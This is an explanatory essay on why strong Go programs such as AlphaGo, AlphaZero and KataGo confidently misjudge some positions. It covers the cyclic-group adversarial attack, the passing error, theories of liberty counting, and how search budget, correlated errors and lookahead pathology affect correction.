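Google, DeepMind's parent company, gave the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for the chance of Lee's move 78 and of AlphaGo's own move 37 in the second game, which AlphaGo won. Many people have taken the figure for move 78 as the explanation for AlphaGo's loss. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that the figure for move 37 was the engineers' estimate of the chance that a human would have played it. If both figures are priors from the policy network, then AlphaGo's search was big enough to find and choose a move with a prior of 0.0001, at least at the root. Move 78, a wedge, was harder to find in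 advance because, until Lee played it, it was only one of many replies inside the tree.

The low figure doesn't explain the reply at K10, however. By then the wedge was on the board, so the search no longer had to discover it. AlphaGo needed to find L10 or the flaw in K10, and we can't infer those moves' priors from the chance of Lee playing L11.

A low prior could still have hurt AlphaGo indirectly. MCTS can keep the part of its tree that matches the moves played, so it starts with a lot of completed search after an expected move but very little after a surprise. A contributor to Solomon's thread suggested that AlphaGo's usual minute of search was therefore much less useful on move 79 than on other turns. Another objected that the evaluation stayed high until move 87, so a somewhat longer search at move 79 would probably not have exposed the problem. The objection is reasonable, since the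 search at move 87 started eight plies closer to the bad outcome.

Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main developers, discussed the mistake in a lecture on 29 June 2016, covered in Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016). His slide, which a viewer copied into wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. The answer may have been too deep in the tree (the horizon effect), or the value network may have been weak because it had seen too few similar positions in training. Huang didn't list a low prior as a separate cause, but it can produce the first problem by keeping the search from going deep enough along the right line.

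Huang also said that the latest version of AlphaGo answered move 78 correctly. The viewer had the impression that DeepMind had mostly trained it for longer. That fits either of Huang's explanations, because more training changes both the value network and the policy network. An audience member asked how many similar holes the network contained, which a correct answer in one known position could not show.

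### Delusions

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, later called errors of this kind delusions. Communications of the ACM described them in an interview with him as persistent holes in AlphaGo's evaluation. Silver said in a podcast that the team had known about them before the match. They appeared in about one game in five and could last for tens of moves, so he predicted a 4–1 result. The prediction was correct, but a rate of one in five would produce exactly one such game in a five-game match only about 41% of the time, so the match alone is weak evidence for the rate.

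The fifth game showed how hard it was for AlphaGo's developers to recognise a delusion. After watching it misjudge game four, they became convinced that it was misjudging game five too. Hassabis's match report mentions an early move that looked like a mistake. AlphaGo evaluated its position as winning throughout, and it did win. Silver recalled that the team realised only in the last few moves that it was winning.

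David Silver's remedy was more self-play. In a podcast quoted in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, he argued that a system must be able to correct its own errors, and that the way to do this was "more iterations of reinforcement learning". AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat its predecessor by 100 games to none. But self-play can correct a misjudged position only if it reaches the position and one side finds the refutation, and a very low prior can prevent both.

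### A pass rated as a certain win

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues found an error of this sort in an AlphaZero agent. They trained the agent themselves using DeepMind's published method, then trained an opponent to beat it. The agent was strong enough that its policy network, without search, won every game against the older Go programs Pachi and GNU Go.

The opponent kept playing until the board was almost full. Then both players passed and the opponent won on points, although AlphaZero had predicted its own win until the end. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the game to AlphaZero, but the computer rules counted those stones.

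AlphaZero's network gave passing a very low prior, so the pass did not enter the search tree until the very end of the game. When the search tried it, the value network returned 1.0, a certain win on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. Enough search lowered the value, in one instance to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway.

It is strange for a move with a low prior to end up with the most visits, but the selection rule allows it. Take an invented search of 800 iterations in which the best alternative has a value of 0.60, and ignore the exploration terms:

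- The first 100 visits go to other moves.
- The search then tries the pass, gets 1.0, and returns to it until it has 300 visits.
- At that point it finds the refutation, and every further visit to the pass returns 0.
- After 200 of these visits, the average for the pass has fallen to 300/500, or 0.60, level with the alternative.

Even if all 200 remaining iterations go to the alternative, it will have at most 300 visits against 500 for the pass, so the agent passes.

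Choosing the most-visited move is normally safer than choosing the move with the highest average value, but here it meant that a false value still affected the choice after the search had begun to correct it. With a higher prior, the search would have tried the pass earlier and had more time to correct the value before AlphaZero had to move.

The refutation was probably another pass, which would end the game and let the search score it by the rules instead of using the value network. The network's 1.0 must therefore be for a position in an unfinished game, after AlphaZero had passed and before its opponent did. If the network also gave the opponent's pass a low prior, the search would have been slow to explore the one reply that showed the loss.

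The 1.0 was wrong under the computer rules AlphaZero was playing by, even if it was winning by human standards and lost on a technicality. Its own search, which used those rules, lowered the value of the pass once that move had enough visits. Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that self-play produced boards like this only at the very start of training, when the agent still played badly, and that the network lost what it had learned about them after the agent improved and they stopped appearing.

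## Why was KataGo certain of winning games it was about to lose?

KataGo misjudges its own cyclic groups, which are connected groups of stones that form a ring. An opponent who knows about this weakness can surround and capture the ring while KataGo still estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Wang and colleagues discovered the weakness in 2022 using an adversary, an agent trained to beat one fixed opponent. The adversary plays Go badly, but it beat KataGo in 973 of 1,000 games.

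### A ring and its capture

A Go expert on the team analyzed one of the adversary's wins move by move. KataGo played Black, with 1,600 visits per move. White, the adversary, opened so poorly that KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The estimate was reasonable, since a strong human would also have had a large advantage in that position.

On move 20 White began to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. These stones were dead by normal standards. White put most of its other stones on the second and third lines from the edge, and Black took over the centre. The researchers suspect that Black's strength in the centre helped White later, because Black could leave White's moves there unanswered.

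White began using the dead stones at move 74. Over the next hundred moves or so, the black stones around them joined into a loop, with white stones inside and a growing wall of white stones outside. A loop with enemy stones on both sides needs two eyes, like any other group, or it has to capture some of the surrounding stones before it runs out of liberties.

Black's last chance came on move 189. A straightforward defensive move would have saved the ring and kept a huge lead, and the expert thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found it. Black played elsewhere and could not recover, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

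Games like this end with large margins. *Cyclic attack*, a page of game records on the project's website, has ten sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It gives up most of the board for one capture, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

### How certain KataGo was

KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until it suddenly collapsed, often just one move before the group was captured. By then it was usually too late to save the group and avoid losing the game.

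Wang and colleagues measured KataGo's prediction loss at each position as −ln(p), where p is the probability that KataGo gave to the player who went on to win. A 50% forecast has a loss of 0.69 whoever wins, while a 99% forecast has a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. An agent whose 99% forecasts are right 99 times out of 100 therefore has an average loss of about 0.056. If it gives itself a 99% chance of winning a game that it loses, its loss for that forecast is about eighty times the average.

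In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's average prediction loss fell close to its self-play level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. Play often continued long after the ring was captured, as in the game above, so much of this improvement may have come too late to warn KataGo of the capture.

In some games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning oscillated wildly before settling on a certain loss. In one randomly chosen game, it swung up and down between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone and have to play elsewhere in between.

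The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident. Its network had learned from games against KataGo, which included many captured rings as well as failed attempts to capture them. Also, while KataGo's network estimates the result of a game between two copies of KataGo, the adversary's network estimates the result against this particular victim, which may save its ring by chance. Some of the adversary's uncertainty was therefore about what KataGo would do next.

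KataGo sometimes saved a ring by chance, so even its wins are weak evidence that it recognised the danger. The expert looked at ten games that the adversary lost, and in every one the adversary had led KataGo into a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four games the adversary could have captured the group immediately or on its next turn but let it escape, in some cases because it was simulating a KataGo that does no search. In the other six KataGo broke out, mostly with moves it might have played anyway to finish off a won game.

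### A weak opponent

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. The adversary used 600. Its win rate fell when KataGo searched more, but it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits.

The adversary that beat KataGo was itself a weak Go player. Tony Wang, a co-author and a novice at the game, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games in a month on KGS, an online Go server, and ended up with a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary was at some disadvantage against humans because it chose its moves as if they would reply like KataGo. But its strategy transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo, so the researchers doubted that modeling its human opponents better would have helped much.

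Beginners beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Overall playing strength can't explain this cycle. The adversary wins because of something specific to KataGo, or to programs like it.

The researchers tested how far the weakness extends by running the same adversary, without training it further, against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it himself. *Human games*, another page on the project's website, gives several of his results.

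| Victim | Search per move | Attacker | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 4,096 visits | Adversary | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 visits | Adversary | 8 of 132 (6.1%) |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | Adversary | 5 of 142 (3.5%) |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Pelrine | 6 of 9 |
| JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot on KGS | not given | Pelrine | 14 of 15 |

The adversary's win rates of 6.1% and 3.5% are notable because both programs were playing at a level where the best humans almost never win. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 essay on the result, one of the researchers calculated that a player who scored 3.5% against the top-ranked human would be among the best 250 in the world. The adversary won these games even though the same researcher, a weak amateur, could beat it. It also still simulated KataGo's replies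 when it played the other programs, so it repeatedly mispredicted their moves.

The rates are probably low because the adversary is closely tailored to how KataGo plays. David Wu, KataGo's creator, wrote in the same discussion that he had tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and that all three misjudged cyclic groups as badly as KataGo did. Pelrine's results also support this explanation, since a human can adjust the attack to the opponent.

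To beat the program, he sets up a small group where the program will surround it, loosely surrounds the resulting ring of stones, and then fills the ring's liberties before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. In his one loss to JBXKata005, he captured the ring, but the bot still had more points. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

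Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 three, five and nine handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. With nine, a top professional would beat any opponent virtually every time. At move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement was full of defects, and the bot could easily have made its group live or captured some of the stones around it. It did neither, and resigned at move 227. The handicap only added to a lead that was already large in the adversary's games, and it didn't help because the bot still left its ring undefended.

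### The passing error

Before producing the ring attack, the same training method produced a cruder adversary that beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. This adversary occupies a corner, scatters a few stones through KataGo's much larger territory and passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game.

Under the computer rules KataGo trained with, the scattered stones stay on the board. The empty points they share with KataGo's stones therefore count for neither player, and KataGo loses. The AlphaZero agent that Timbers and colleagues beat made a very similar mistake.

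Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After KataGo's final move, its value network gave it a winning chance above 99.5% in every game. Its predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's network predicted the score of the same games with a typical error of less than 2 points, compared with about 223 for KataGo's.

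KataGo is nearly certain of winning when it makes either error, but the passing error is much easier to correct. A search that tries KataGo's pass reaches the end of the game, where the rules give the true score. The passing adversary could not exploit KataGo once KataGo used 32 visits per move. Forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had moves outside its secure territory also stopped the attack, and the adversary lost all 1,600 test games.

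No such simple rule can prevent the ring mistake. Many moves can separate the mistake from the capture, and a program can't just refuse to build rings, because surrounding an enemy group is often good play. The version of KataGo that lost its ring in the game described earlier already had the rule against early passing.

### What happens when one stone changes

These positions contain large groups, enemy stones in unusual places and long races to fill liberties, any of which could confuse a network. To isolate the effect of the ring, Wang and colleagues made pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, taken from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The change moves the score by at most one point and doesn't affect the best next moves or any group's liberties or prospects of survival.

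Many versions of KataGo's network nonetheless evaluated the two boards very differently. Wu found the same thing in his own tests. The error went away when he broke the ring, even if the group inside was still completely surrounded. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly inside or outside.

This is good evidence that search alone doesn't explain the error. The horizon effect and a neglected reply both depend on how far or how widely the program searches, but the two boards require the same moves at the same depth. The researchers also ran this test without search. The network itself gives the wrong value, and the closed ring triggers the error.

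### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu's explanation begins with how information moves across the board in KataGo's convolutional network. Each layer combines the information at a point with that of its immediate neighbours. Information from further away has to move step by step through many layers, which Wu compared to a game of telephone.

A network like this could learn to count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. Suppose a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own to the north. It then passes a total of four to its western neighbour. In a line of stones, or a group that branches like a tree, each total stops growing once it includes every liberty on its side, so adding the totals from all sides to a stone's own liberties gives the right count.

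In a ring, the totals never reach an end, so they count the same liberties repeatedly. Suppose a simplified ring of 20 stones has four liberties, each touching only one stone. A total travelling clockwise reaches 4 after 20 layers, when it has gone round once, and 8 after 40 layers, when it has gone round twice. Another total of 8 arrives from the other direction, so a stone with no liberties of its own adds them to get 16. A group with four liberties may be in serious danger, while one with 16 can usually ignore an attack for a long time. The error therefore makes the group look safer than it is, which is consistent with KataGo's confidence.

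A correct count would need a record of which points it had already included. Programmers make the same mistake when they write a routine that walks through connected points but forget to mark the ones it has visited. Such a routine works on trees but fails on loops. The fix needs more memory, and training would seldom reward it. Wu estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for another reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common but cause no trouble because they fit within a few layers.

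Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. The essay's author doubted that it could be a complete explanation, because KataGo handles simpler problems in which a group has interior liberties. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so KataGo's success with them supports his theory.

The theory has more trouble explaining a ring with one stone missing. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo can misjudge such a group too, although a total of liberties shouldn't be able to cross an empty point. The network might treat two stones as connected when their owner can easily join them, as good players do. If so, the theory could still be right, but the network is doing something more complicated than adding up liberties along solid chains of stones.

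### Layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked for where in the network the two boards in each pair begin to differ. KataGo's network had about 40 main layers, each with 256 channels. A channel is a map of the board that records one kind of information. The maps for the ring and the broken ring were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board.

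The same channels stood out in a pair of positions that the researchers made by hand. They also stood out when the researchers compared the original network, on the same position, with a later version that had trained on cyclic positions. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe in any case. As a control, the researchers moved one stone in a position whose ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

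The control shows that the channels do not react to just any small change on the board. The pattern also shows that the network processes the two boards differently, and that something inside it responds strongly to the closed ring.

It's less clear that the error starts at layer 26. The overall differences between the original and retrained networks become pronounced earlier, around layers 21 and 22, and the researchers thought layer 26 might only show the effects most strongly. They did not alter the channels to see whether the evaluation would change. The late layer fits Wu's theory, because a total needs many layers to travel round a large ring, but any calculation that depends on the shape of a whole group would also have to come late in a convolutional network.

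### The same mistake in a transformer

Wu attributes the misjudgment to a network that passes information only between neighbours and to a shortage of examples. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the first explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. Each layer of a vision transformer lets every part of the board exchange information with every other part. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, explains that the researchers hoped this would help with rings too large for a convolutional network to take in at once.

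The transformer had 16 layers and learned only from games against itself, so it could not have copied the mistake from KataGo's games. The team rated it level with the top professionals at 32,768 visits per move. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals, beating Yilun Yang and splitting two games with Ryan Li, according to *Vision transformer*, the project's page of the transformer's games.

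At the same 65,536 visits, the program lost 78% of its games to a version of the cyclic adversary that had trained further against it. In one game, the adversary had set up its inner group by move 49, and the program closed a ring around that group on move 248. From move 283 the ring could not be saved, and the adversary captured it on move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack.

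A shared cause is more likely than two separate faults that happen to involve the same shape. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, also won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. This suggests that the adversary with extra training had not simply found a new weakness that looked like the old one. The program misjudged cyclic positions even on an 11 × 11 board, where a ring has to be small.

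The experiment therefore shows that the error can occur without a convolutional network, though the architecture may still affect it. Tseng and colleagues left open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. They also mention another group's hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust on a set of cyclic positions than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

A faulty count also remains a possible explanation. A transformer can compare two distant stones directly, but it still has to work out whether a chain of other stones connects them, and it could learn a shortcut for this that fails on loops. Wu had said before the experiment that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The result rules out the claim that the network makes the mistake because it can directly compare only neighbouring points.

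### What self-play leaves out

Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely remaining cause. If both copies of an agent treat a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, and the results of their games reinforce the mistake. The adversary avoided this problem because it trained against an opponent whose mistakes it did not share.

Some evidence suggests that KataGo misjudged certain positions because it had seen too few like them in training. The passing adversary's accurate predictions show that a neural network can learn to judge positions that KataGo's network gets badly wrong, if it sees them in training. Wu reported that KataGo's evaluations of rings shifted dramatically within two months once a few tenths of a percent of its training games started from cyclic positions. This suggests that the shortage of examples mattered a great deal, although later adversaries still found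 rings that the retrained program misjudged.

KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the transformer all learned by AlphaZero-style self-play, so their shared weakness doesn't show whether the cause is self-play or neural networks in general. Tseng and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities. Distinguishing them would require a comparison that is still missing, in which an equally strong program is trained another way, for instance against a varied population of opponents, and tested on rings.

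According to the best-supported current account, these networks learn a rule for judging whether groups are safe, but the rule fails on large rings, and self-play produces too few endangered rings to correct it. The single-stone test strongly supports the part about rings. The exact rule is still a hypothesis, and may be Wu's count or something similar.

### Ke Jie and Shin Jin-seo in 2026

In August 2026, Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by playing dumb. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, he said the person makes disorderly moves, which the program follows passively until it is worn down, even after a head start of nine stones. He said researchers had first used a very weak AI against a strong one, and humans then found they could do the same.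 He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this.

The weak AI and the nine stones closely match the cyclic attack, so he was probably describing that attack rather than a new discovery. The post includes no game record and mentions no program other than AlphaGo. His claim about AlphaGo is a guess, though a plausible one because many related programs have the weakness.

The adversary's stones look aimless, but they build an inner group, draw a ring of KataGo's stones around it and close off the outside. "Disorderly" is therefore also a misleading description of why the attack works. Wang and colleagues tried several simple strategies, including random legal moves, random moves near the edge and mirroring the opponent's moves, and none worked well once KataGo used even four visits per move.

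A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo in a very different way. He won a three-game match in Seoul by two games to one, receiving a two-stone handicap in every game. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that he lost the first game badly after unexpected moves in the opening, then won the next two, the last on 21 July by 11.5 points.

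The handicap put KataGo behind from the first move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values it at about 17 points. Shin, who went on to win, began the third game 18.5 points ahead with an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). A confident misjudgment would require KataGo to rate itself as almost certain to win a lost position, and nothing in the reports of the match suggests that it did.

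(The 99% wasn't a forecast of how Shin would do against KataGo, either. Such estimates assume that both sides play about as well as the program, and he lost the first game with the same two stones.)

The margins are also evidence against a blind spot. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, so KataGo had made up about 12 of the 17 points it started behind. In the third it made up about 7. KataGo outplayed him after the handicap in both games, but each game ended before it caught up. A program that loses a ring typically gives away a huge lead in one capture.

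According to 羊城晚报, Shin tried to keep his lead in the second game by choosing the flying dagger, a large, complicated corner opening that settles much of the board early and so left KataGo less room to catch up. He came under heavy pressure in the middle game and at one point thought he was losing, but won with accurate endgame play. In the third game, the two sides mostly competed for territory without a fierce middle-game fight.

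The flying dagger has been a weakness of Go programs before. The transformer lost to Ryan Li after misplaying the same opening. But KataGo had trained on specially constructed positions to fix that problem, and Shin said he chose the opening to reduce the space on the board. KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours. His win is evidence of how well the best human can defend a head start under those conditions. Since he didn't try the cyclic attack, we can't tell from the match whether KataGo is still vulnerable to it.

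## Does more search correct a wrong evaluation?

More search often corrects a wrong evaluation. Once a search gets past a misjudged position to the end of the game, or to a position that the network evaluates correctly, the wrong evaluation carries less weight. KataGo's passing error, for example, made it lose almost every game without search, but the error disappears quickly as search increases. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the passing adversary won only 15% of games. Wang and colleagues then let the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well as its network. That raised the adversary's win rate at 8 visits to 88%, but at 16 visits it still won only 8% of games.

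An agent with unlimited search wouldn't need an evaluation function. KataGo's games against the cyclic adversary show how well a large but finite search corrects a wrong evaluation when the refutation is harder to reach.

### KataGo's losses by search budget

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
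| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

When KataGo's search grew about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to ten million, its win rate rose from 2.7% to 28%. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of the games. Ten million visits took more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware at the time. With only 50 games, the true loss rate could be anywhere between about 58% and 84%, so the drop from 82% may be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large for that.

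The adversary's falling win rate doesn't prove that KataGo judges rings better when it searches more. The adversary chose its moves as if KataGo did no search, an assumption that becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. The adversary had also never trained against more than 131,072 visits. And KataGo might build fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better.

To avoid these problems, Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on single positions. Their Go expert took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each game, he found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. He chose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. KataGo then searched each position again with more visits.

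| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

This is better evidence that search improves KataGo's judgment, although ten hand-picked positions are a small sample. In one of the two remaining positions, KataGo still preferred a losing move at 500,000 visits. In the other, it preferred a move that only postponed the decision.

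KataGo also faced harder traps when it searched more. The researchers compared 25 of these low-search losses with 25 losses to the fully trained adversary at ten million visits. The average number of moves from KataGo's last chance to escape to the capture of the ring rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The adversary had probably learned to set traps that take longer to close. Selection may also explain some of the difference, because KataGo would escape the shallower traps at ten million visits, so those games would not be among its losses.

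Finally, they took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits for each. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion is about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

A billion visits can miss a capture that is perhaps eight moves away. With 150 legal moves at each turn, there are about 2.6 × 10^17 sequences of eight moves, so the search depends on the network to suggest which ones to try. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) studied UCT on artificial game trees with a hidden winning strategy. The time UCT needed to find the strategy grew exponentially with the depth of the moves that the player had to get right. Averaging also made early wrong choices slow to undo.

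### Errors that averaging can't remove

Suppose a search averages n evaluations of positions beneath a move. Each evaluation has an error with variance σ², and any two of the errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the sum has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

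More evaluations shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first term, σ²ρ, unchanged. With σ = 0.2, the typical error of the average (its standard deviation) is:

| Evaluations | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.181 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.066 | 0.179 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.063 | 0.179 |

If the errors in a search's evaluations have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the average of any number of evaluations is no more accurate than the average of 1/ρ independent ones. At ρ = 0.8, averaging ten thousand evaluations is about as accurate as averaging 1.25 independent ones.

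The 0.8 is only an illustration, but the correlation is likely to be high in a blind spot. A ring of stones stays on the board from one move to the next, so nearly every position the search reaches before the capture contains it. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) makes the more general point that an evaluation function that is wrong about a position is likely to be wrong about the positions that follow from it.

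A shared error doesn't always lead to a bad move. If the network overrates every position by 0.2, all the moves look 0.2 too good and their order stays the same. Zuckerman and colleagues mention an experiment on the chess ending of king and rook against king, in which deeper search made the evaluations less accurate but improved the choice of moves, because the errors were similar across positions.

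KataGo's ring is different because the error varies by move. Suppose one move saves the ring and wins, for a true value of +1, while every other move loses the ring and the game, for −1. A network that evaluates the ring as safe might give every move about 0.98. Its error is then about 0.02 for the saving move and nearly 2 for the others. For the losing moves, search averages thousands of evaluations that all contain this same error, so the saving move still looks like a wasted turn.

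Search can correct this error only if some of its visits continue past the capture. If a tenth of the visits beneath a losing move do so and return −1, the move's average value falls from 0.98 to about 0.78, which is usually enough for the search to prefer another move. But most of the alternatives also lose the ring, and they are still valued at 0.98 because the search hasn't refuted them yet. It may have to refute many losing moves, one at a time, before it finds the one that saves the ring.

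### Why the chosen move tends to look too good

Even unbiased evaluations become too optimistic once an agent picks the highest. Suppose ten moves are all worth 0.50 and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The agent chooses the move with the largest error in its favour. Measured in standard deviations, the chance that all ten errors are below x is Φ(x)^10, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single one is. The largest of the ten therefore averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the chosen move looks worth

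$$0.50 + 1.54 \times 0.10 \approx 0.65$$

With two moves, the chosen move would look worth about 0.56, and with a hundred, about 0.75. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error in their earlier paper on the effect but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. When one move is clearly best, the agent usually picks it because of its true value.

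In the example with ten equal moves, the agent is too optimistic but loses nothing, because every move is worth 0.50. Errors do more harm when some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, an agent might choose among nine ordinary moves worth 0.50, with errors of 0.05, and one move into an unfamiliar kind of position, worth 0.40, with an error of 0.20. It picks the unfamiliar move about one time in five, although that move is the worst of the ten. When it does, it estimates the move's value at about 0.68 on average. If the error for that move were also 0.05, the agent would pick it well under 1% of the time.

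The usual correction pulls each estimate towards the average, more strongly when the estimate is unreliable. An AlphaZero-style network doesn't output how reliable its estimates are, so the agent can't apply this correction directly.

MCTS partly corrects overestimates because it visits a move more often when the move looks good. If the errors beneath that move are independent, the new evaluations bring its average back down. In the first example, a hundred independent evaluations per move would cut the error from 0.10 to 0.01, and the chosen move would look worth only about 0.515. The extra visits do little to correct an error that the evaluations share.

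### When deeper search gives worse moves

More search can also make decisions worse, an effect called search pathology or lookahead pathology. According to *Pathology in Single Agent Search*, Beal and Nau discovered it independently while trying to explain why minimax reduces the errors of an evaluation function. In their models, minimax amplified those errors. Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) described an infinite class of game trees in which deeper search makes decisions increasingly random.

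Zuckerman and colleagues give a simple derivation. Each player has two moves per turn, and the evaluation function labels a position a win or a loss and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. Instead of evaluating a position directly, the program looks one ply ahead:

- If both moves win, the program gets the position wrong only by misjudging both, which happens 1% of the time.
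- If one move wins and the other loses, it has to misjudge the winning move and get the losing one right, which happens 9% of the time.
- If both moves lose, a single mistake makes the position look won. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

Looking ahead nearly doubles the chance of mistaking a lost position for a win. This is the optimizer's curse with only two possible values, win and loss. Any game that both players have a chance of winning contains such positions, so Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game is pathological in places. Whether deeper search is worse overall depends on how these positions combine with the rest of the tree.

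*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) works out the result for a game that Judea Pearl invented to study search. The board is a grid of squares, each with a random 1 or 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half and throwing one half away, and the last square decides the winner. Counting the remaining 1s is a sensible evaluation function. Nau looked at positions where one of the two available moves wins and the other loses. With 15 moves left, a one-ply search chose the winning move 58.8% of the time, but a 13-ply search chose it only 50.1% of the time, hardly better than chance. At 14 plies the count becomes exact and the program always chooses correctly.

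The deeper searches chose worse moves even though they used better evaluations, so a poor evaluation function near the end of the game can't be the reason. The count gets much more accurate as the board shrinks, and with three moves left, a one-ply search was right 94.7% of the time.

Nau then changed only how he filled in the board. He randomly assigned +1 or −1 to each branch of the game tree, and a final square got a 1 if the numbers on the path to it added up to more than zero. Positions close together in the tree share most of their path, so they tend to have similar values. In simulations with 14 moves left, the share of correct choices now rose from 87.7% at a search depth of one ply to 98.1% at twelve.

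According to Nau, chess and checkers programs benefit from deeper search because these games resemble the second version. One move usually changes a chess position only a little, so strong positions tend to lead to other strong positions. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* (1985) also points out that the artificial games all end at the same depth, while real games can end early. If enough positions higher in the tree end the game, the pathology disappears, because the search then finds some exact results among its estimates.

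Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, combined simulations with tests on two chess endings, the African board game Kalah and the 8-puzzle, a single-player sliding-tile puzzle. Three conditions made pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, more likely. The first is a large number of available moves per turn, because taking the maximum over more values gives more chances of picking an erroneous one. The second is low similarity between neighbouring positions. The third is an evaluation function with few distinct values, because a deeper search then often returns the same value for every move.

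Deeper search helped overall in the chess endings, but 5.5% to 9.2% of the positions were pathological, meaning that searching deeper led to worse decisions. In the 8-puzzle, 19.7% of positions were pathological. A modified form of Kalah was the first real game in which pathology appeared throughout. Pathology therefore rarely affects a whole game, but it is less rare in individual positions.

### The same effect in Monte Carlo tree search

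These results are about minimax, but Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested UCT. They used artificial games in which they could set how likely a move was to lose a won position. Every position is a win for one side. When the player to move can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at 1 only one does.

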